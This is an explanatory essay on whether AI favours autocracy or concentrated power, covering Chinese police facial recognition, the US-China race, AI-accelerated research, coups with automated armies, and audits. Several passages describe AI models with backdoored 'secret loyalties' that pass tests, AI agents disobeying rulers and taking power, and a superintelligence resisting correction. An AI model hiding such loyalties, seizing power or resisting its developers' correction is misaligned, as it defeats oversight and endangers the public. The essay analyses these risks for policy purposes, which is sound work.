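Rulers have a reason to support technology that helps them stay in power. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI-tocracy* by studying facial recognition in China. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts and the software releases of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

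Unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an area below the level of a province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Officials who expected trouble might have bought the systems anyway, so the study also used weather as an instrument for unrest. Thunder, for example, can affect whether people protest on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China. This gave larger estimates, between 0.35 and 0.38. Police forces also bought more cameras after unrest, and those that bought AI went on to hire fewer officers.

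The systems seem to have reduced later unrest. Some kinds of weather make unrest more likely, but they had a smaller effect where the police already had more AI:

effect of favorable weather on unrest = 0.918 − 0.227 × police AI

Police AI is measured here in standard deviations from the average. An increase of one standard deviation reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, to 0.691. AI and cameras together reduced it by more than half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better local government. The police AI result is the least certain part of the study, because the estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level in two of the four versions.

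Finally, the contracts helped the companies that won them. Before their first contract, these companies had each released about 22 software products. Two years after winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, they had released about 10 more than expected, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. Beraja and colleagues suggest that access to police data helped, since companies can use what they learn from it in other products. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people.

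Political connections could also explain the gain. To check this, the study compared police suppliers with companies whose first contract came from another public body in an area with as much unrest. The police suppliers still released 4 to 10 more products, depending on the version of the analysis, though the difference was not statistically significant in one version that adjusted for company size and contract value. They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. That is a large increase, but it rests on few cases, because only about 1 percent of companies with such contracts exported at all.

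Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation can reinforce each other when the technology strengthens the ruler and the ruler's demand for it leads to progress in other uses. They think this may also help explain Soviet aerospace and imperial Germany's chemical industry. Such an autocracy could remain at the technological frontier without becoming more open.

The study is strong evidence that autocrats don't always hold back advanced technology, but it doesn't show that autocracy is better for innovation overall. Most of the new products were small improvements, and we can't tell from the data whether facial recognition drew engineers away from other fields. Police contracts that followed calm periods also helped commercial software, so suppliers may benefit mainly from the money and data. Democracies can provide both. The American military, for example, paid for the early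 internet.

Facial recognition is also an unusually favorable case for an autocrat. People can't easily change their faces or DNA to please a government, and facial-recognition software, unlike a language model, can't give answers that a ruler dislikes.

### The United States and China

The strongest public language models in late 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

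The table compares the two countries on other measures. The investment figures come from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the researcher figures from the think tank MacroPolo, and the robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics. MacroPolo's figures cover roughly the top fifth of AI researchers, judged by papers accepted at a leading conference.

| Measure | United States | China |
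|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| Top AI researchers working there, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| Top AI researchers with a first degree from there, 2022 | 18% | 47% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 |

The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in models. The research group Epoch AI reported in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work. China is making some progress. TechNode reported in December that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek already runs much of the live traffic for one of its models on Chinese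 chips.

American export controls explain part of this shortage. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was chips, not money. But the controls came too late to explain how the United States got ahead. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

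Europe has free elections, a free press and good universities, yet it produced only three notable AI models in 2024, compared with 15 from China and 40 from the United States, according to the Stanford report. If political openness mattered most, Europe should be ahead of China. Large capital markets and existing technology giants seem to matter more.

Openness still helped the United States in some ways. Many of its best AI researchers grew up in China and chose to leave, much as French Protestants once took their skills to England. American researchers can also leave their employers and compete with them. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, several to start companies, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Investors may be more willing to risk money in a country where companies can sue the government.

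However, China has some of the same advantages. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others compete fiercely, and their engineers can change jobs or start companies. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. China's AI industry is better evidence for the benefits of economic competition to innovation than for those of centralized control.

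AI adoption does not closely follow political systems either. Microsoft estimated that over 60 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore used generative AI in late 2025, compared with about 28 percent in the United States. China's official internet agency counted 515 million generative AI users in mid-2025, or about 37 percent of the population. China also installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

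Chips and capital probably account for most of the current gap between the two countries. Political openness may have contributed to the American lead through immigration and secure investment, but a comparison of two countries can't measure how much.

### A few companies in the lead

The American lead also depends on a few very large companies. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, much of it for AI. Very few companies can afford to compete at this scale, and most rely on chips made by one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC.

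The leaders are close rivals, however. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The previous record, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equaled about four months of progress. On November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

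Benchmarks can make the companies look closer than they are. When Epoch graded the two models by hand on tasks from its own work, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models. Because AI now speeds up AI research, a small lead could become harder to close.

Customers have benefited from rapidly falling prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Better chips and methods would reduce costs even without competition, but a monopolist could keep more of the savings. Open-weight models, including those from companies in an autocracy, also limit what American companies can charge, because customers can switch to one with similar abilities.

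### If machines do the research

Free societies have had an advantage partly because research depended on people who could hide their ideas or leave. AI could reduce this advantage by making censorship more selective. In Knutsen's model, dictators restrict information more harshly when they can't tell what is politically dangerous from what is economically useful. An AI censor that could tell the difference might let engineers read everything about chip design while blocking political criticism.

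Automated research could weaken the link between openness and innovation much further. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A government with similar agents could give them uncensored scientific papers inside a guarded data center while keeping those papers from its citizens, and it would not lose the agents to emigration as it can lose human researchers.

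Mathematics is an easy case because a computer can check a proof, but most other sciences need experiments. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists. Of these, 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Testing still requires laboratories, patients and people willing to report that a favored idea has failed.

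AI models may also be poor at criticizing one another's work. Epoch found that current models doing research tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempts and favor their own output over better human work. If a state relied on copies of one model, one mistaken assumption could affect all of its research, as it could if one planner chose every trial. Running several different models would help, but only if the ruler accepted results he disliked. A ruler like Stalin could order the models not to study genetics. If some countries remained outside his control, farmers there could still show that he was wrong by growing better crops.

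## Could one actor gain enough power to end the competition?

Every advantage of pluralistic power, including faster growth and quicker correction of mistakes, helps open societies only if they survive long enough to benefit. A ruler who bans genetics, for example, falls behind only while farmers elsewhere are free to grow better crops. A less efficient ruler can therefore win by removing rivals first.

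These advantages also work slowly. Democracy seems to add 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth for about 25 years. Even if a half-point gain lasted indefinitely, a democracy's economy would take about 140 years to double in size relative to an autocratic rival's. An autocrat who gained an overwhelming lead within a few years would win long before then.

In 221 BC the state of Qin conquered its last rival and ended more than two centuries of competition between Chinese states. Its harsh government fell to revolts within 15 years, so Qin had won without governing well. But the system of rival states did not return, because the Han dynasty soon reunified the country. Advanced AI might let a ruler win as Qin did and then prevent the revolts.

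### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI company can use its models to help build better ones, which can then speed up its research further. If this feedback is strong enough, a small lead could become a very large one.

The best outside evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

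The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms:

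pace of progress = growth in computing power + growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose buying computers and improving algorithms each contribute 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. Doubling the total to 4 without buying computers any faster requires algorithms to contribute 3, so they must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally and only labor increases, the rate of progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labor, so tripling that rate takes 3² = 9 times as much labor.

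Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which puts the required increase at 4-fold to 9-fold. The required increase grows over time because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's rough guess for today is 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) within a year. But the pace may level off. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, apparently because of models that reason through a problem before answering. Two straight lines fitted those three measures best, which suggests that progress sped up once rather than continuing to accelerate.

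However, public models may not show the whole trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Even a strong feedback effect does not necessarily let the leader pull away, because its rivals can automate their research too. If two companies are on the same path, three months apart, and research becomes ten times as fast at both, the leader's advantage grows from three months of progress to what used to take two and a half years. The follower will still reach each point three months after the leader, so the danger depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible in those three months. OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly equal public models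 in November 2026, but those models do not show how far each company's internal ones have advanced.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that when two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes do not change. This could end once AI and robots can do all the work. A country could then use its output to build more workers, and a bigger economy could build them faster. Forethought, a research organization, represents this kind of growth with a simple formula:

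Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the number of years, and k is how strongly size increases growth. Say the leading country produces 60 percent of world output, the other countries act as one bloc with 40 percent, and k is 0.001. The leader then starts out growing at 6 percent a year and the others at 4 percent:

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
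|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both had grown at a constant 5 percent, the leader would still have 60 percent at the end. The formula gives the leader infinite output a couple of months after the last row, so real growth would have to slow at some point. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth nearly this much.

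Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded with one another, they would form the larger economy, and in this example the American share would fall from 25 to 10 percent in ten years. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others if they unite. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

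Imitation is a bigger obstacle. Foreign companies can train their models on an American model's answers, and engineers can take apart any robot they can buy. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, made similar systems much easier for others to build. American AI companies would also want foreign customers, because most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. A German manufacturer might use American AI to design better robots and then build them in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by American companies.

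Forethought therefore concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks a group that had seized power in a coup might try this, and so might a bloc of democracies that wanted to outgrow autocracies. The analysis leaves out war, but a nuclear-armed country that saw itself becoming powerless might attack the leader's data centers while it still could.

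A company would have an even harder time. In Forethought's example, one has a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion worth of factories and robots, and nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so the company would have to double its own every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Forethought first estimated that, soon after AI matched human abilities, doubling would take about a year. It later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because automated research could greatly improve AI before the race began. But any government would have strong reasons to intervene before a company owned most of the world's factories.

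### Seizing power at home

A government can restrain a company only if the government's leaders have not joined forces with the company or seized power for themselves. Until now, seizing power has required the cooperation of many people. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got inside anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, less than three hours after he declared it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April and credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

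Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. A coup with an automated army might proceed like this:

1. The army replaces many soldiers with AI-controlled machines because rival countries are doing the same.
2. For security reasons, only a few officials can change whose orders the machines follow.
3. One of those officials sends the machines to occupy parliament, the courts and the television stations.
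4. Civil servants refuse to work for the new ruler, and AI systems take over their jobs.

An engineer or a few people at a company could also plot to seize power, just as a general or president could. Davidson and colleagues warn of secret loyalties: an engineer could train a model to behave normally in every test but obey the engineer at a critical moment, and the army might then install that model in its weapons. Or a few people at a company might have sole access to a much more capable model and use it to plan a takeover, hack government systems or design weapons.

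Unreleased models deserve particular attention. As *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out, a company that uses advanced AI internally could acquire state-level cyberweapons and intelligence analysis without a state's democratic checks. It could even gain power over a government without planning to, if the government came to depend on its AI for critical operations.

The danger begins before AI can replace everyone a plotter needs, because a plot with fewer people is easier to keep secret. If each member independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing the plot, a plot of 100 people stays secret 13 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), and a plot of five stays secret 90 percent of the time. Today's AI can't run an army or a ministry by itself, so a plotter would still need many people.

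### Making power permanent

Dictators eventually die, and many lose power earlier because their supporters desert them, their subjects revolt or a foreign army defeats them. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could make a regime far more durable. A ruler could record detailed goals, store exact copies in many places and build AI institutions to pursue those goals. The AI systems could check themselves against the original record, so their goals would not drift the way human successors' goals do. Finnveden and colleagues concluded that such institutions could probably last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

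*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes other ways to entrench power. Better surveillance and lie detection could expose disloyal supporters. AI could also let a government make threats it could not take back, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even when doing so would hurt its own people.

The chance of a regime lasting a given time depends on its risk of falling each year:

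chance of surviving n years = (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

A regime with a 5 percent yearly risk of collapse has about an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 years. Reducing the risk to 0.1 percent raises that chance to 95 percent. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million. No one can be that confident about a design nobody has built, since hidden flaws or a conflict between copies could bring it down. But a regime could do enormous harm in far less time, and a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would give it a 90 percent chance of lasting a century.

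### Reasons to doubt that one actor would dominate

Finnveden and colleagues base their argument on a "dominant institution" that has abundant AGI and faces no serious military or economic rival. Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed. They see no obvious path to one if liberal democracies develop AGI, because elections, individual rights and the separation of powers work against it. They also doubt that rival groups would agree to a permanent settlement enforced by AI when they could use contracts and ordinary laws instead.

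The United States came closer than most to such dominance in 1945, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and had by far the largest economy. It did not use the bomb to conquer its rivals, and its monopoly ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that spies had helped it build. This is encouraging, because it suggests that a dominant country may show restraint and that rivals can copy its technology. But nuclear weapons can't police cities or run factories, so even a ruthless American government would have needed millions of people to govern the world, whereas AI could do those jobs. Rival groups' refusal to give up their power would also offer little protection against a coup, because its leaders would seize power without their consent.

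Weaker actors can join together against a leader. Forethought argues that even members of the strongest bloc might refuse to help it dominate. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to their partners. People who foresee this have a reason not to join the first bloc. But a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop regions from breaking away. Coalitions also take time to work. Several failed against Napoleon before one defeated him in 1814, and the opponents of a leader in AI might have only months.

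AI systems might refuse to obey a dictator. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI agents may have their own goals and come into conflict with the rulers who rely on them. A dictator would then face the same risk that earlier rulers faced from disloyal guards. This would make a human dictatorship less secure, but it would do little to protect everyone else, because an AI that disobeyed the dictator might take power itself. By then, the dictator would have replaced many of the people who could have stopped it.

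A much more pessimistic argument from 2026 holds that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if a democracy built it and the AI did what its controllers wanted. Suppose an American defense agency builds the first one, and the head of the program refuses to give it up. The AI could defeat the army if the president sent it. Congress could not enforce any law it passed, so democracy would survive only if the head of the program allowed it to.

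The argument has two exceptions. Democracy might survive if AI improved slowly and many groups controlled it, so that a new model could never overpower all the copies of the previous one. It might also survive if the superintelligence protected democracy and refused orders to violate people's rights. The superintelligence would then have to resist attempts to change that behavior, so its developers might be unable to correct a mistake in its design.

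The pessimistic argument is strong if one actor has superintelligence and nobody else has anything close. Goldstein and Salib's reply is strong if several independent actors have comparable systems, which is closer to the present situation, so dictatorship is not yet the default outcome. But given METR's findings, it looks more likely than it did a year ago that one actor could suddenly get far ahead, and governments would then have little time to respond.

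### Spreading AI can also spread weapons

Giving powerful AI to many people could keep one actor from dominating everyone else with much better AI, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why it could also be disastrous. He imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. A few people would have destroyed cities, even if almost everyone else were peaceful. He hypothesizes that some future technology will make such devastation extremely likely unless societies become much better at preventing it. He thinks this could require very intrusive surveillance and much stronger global government, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use both.

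Some made-up numbers show the trade-off. Say one person in ten million would use AI to make a deadly virus if they could. If 50 million people had a model that could help, about five would try. If only 100 people had access, the chance that any of them would try is about one in 100,000. But nobody outside that group would be able to stop them from using the model to take power.

Surveillance involves a similar trade-off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that better surveillance could help catch both bioterrorists and people plotting a coup. But it would work much less well against plotters who ran the surveillance system.

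Pluralism requires enough independent actors to check one another, which might mean several companies, a legislature, courts and a number of governments, but it doesn't require giving everyone every capability. Millions of people could use models that refuse to help with weapons, while these institutions had supervised access to stronger ones. This would avoid the worst of both widespread misuse and concentrated power, but it depends on keeping the institutions independent and the stronger models secure. No one could restrict a highly capable open-weight model, because users could remove its safeguards.

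A single international AI project would make theft and reckless competition easier to prevent, but whoever captured it would face no rival with similar AI. Putting several governments in charge would reduce that danger only if none of them could secretly copy the model or change whose orders it followed.

### Outside audits and shared access

Auditors can warn outsiders that a company is pulling ahead or has given someone secret control, and they can correct a company's own assessment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*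 (2026) found that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. An outside audit can therefore give the public an earlier or clearer warning than the company does.

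But METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the data, and Anthropic could decide what METR published. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can at least learn when important evidence is missing. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed, under a voluntary White House accord, to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

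Bills in Congress would add legal force. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval at release would come too late if someone used an unreleased model to seize power. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would address this danger better because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. But all the main proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, so the regulator might do little against a coup by a president, though it could help stop one by a company. A president would find it harder to silence evaluators who also reported to Congress.

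Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing access to powerful AI as well as information about it. If a president can use an advanced model to plan legal strategy or find weaknesses in computer networks, Congress, the courts and other agencies should have a model good enough to help them notice abuses and defend themselves. An army could also buy AI from several developers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's model would not give anyone control of every weapon. Sharing works better for analysis and defense than for weapons design, where each additional user increases the risk of theft or misuse.

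### Who decides which orders AI refuses?

Soldiers in many countries have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and developers could train military AI to do the same. It might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters or to stop a legislature from meeting. This would restore some of the protection that automation removes, if nobody could secretly retrain the system. But many orders are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful. The AI could paralyze an army in wartime if it refused whenever it was uncertain, but it would provide no protection if it always trusted its commander.

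A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how hard it is to decide who should set these limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) describes two rulings that followed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

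Both sides had a reasonable concern. A company that can refuse to supply surveillance tools is an independent check on the government, and the Pentagon's response shows how much a company can lose by acting as one. But a company that can change how an army's AI behaves also has power over the army, and voters did not choose the company's managers. It could use that ability to block lawful orders as well as unlawful ones, or to help someone carry out a coup.

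The safest arrangement would give neither the president nor the developer the final say over the AI's limits. A legislature could write the limits into law, independent testers could check that the AI follows them, and changing its basic instructions could require approval from several bodies. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November. So for now, American companies that insist on such limits risk losing government business.

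### Agreed limits on capability

Companies or governments could also agree not to let anyone's AI become too powerful too quickly. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Such limits could keep the leader within reach of its rivals and give governments time to respond.

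OpenAI's proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it had to choose among eight equally likely options. A lower number indicates a better model, and an agreement could bar anyone from going below a set level without proving that their safeguards work.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) by publishing the company's figures and offering to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies could also get around the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its text prediction. An agreement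 would therefore need several kinds of tests, and inspectors would have to run them on internal models too.

The leading companies could also shape the agreement in their own favor by setting safeguards too expensive for smaller rivals to meet, which would slow AI down but leave it in fewer hands. If the agreement limited American companies but not Chinese ones, the Chinese companies could take the lead, and China, a closed autocracy, controls its companies far more easily than the American government controls its own. If it included China, both countries would have to let each other inspect their most secret data centers, or find a way to measure what happens inside them without revealing how the models work.
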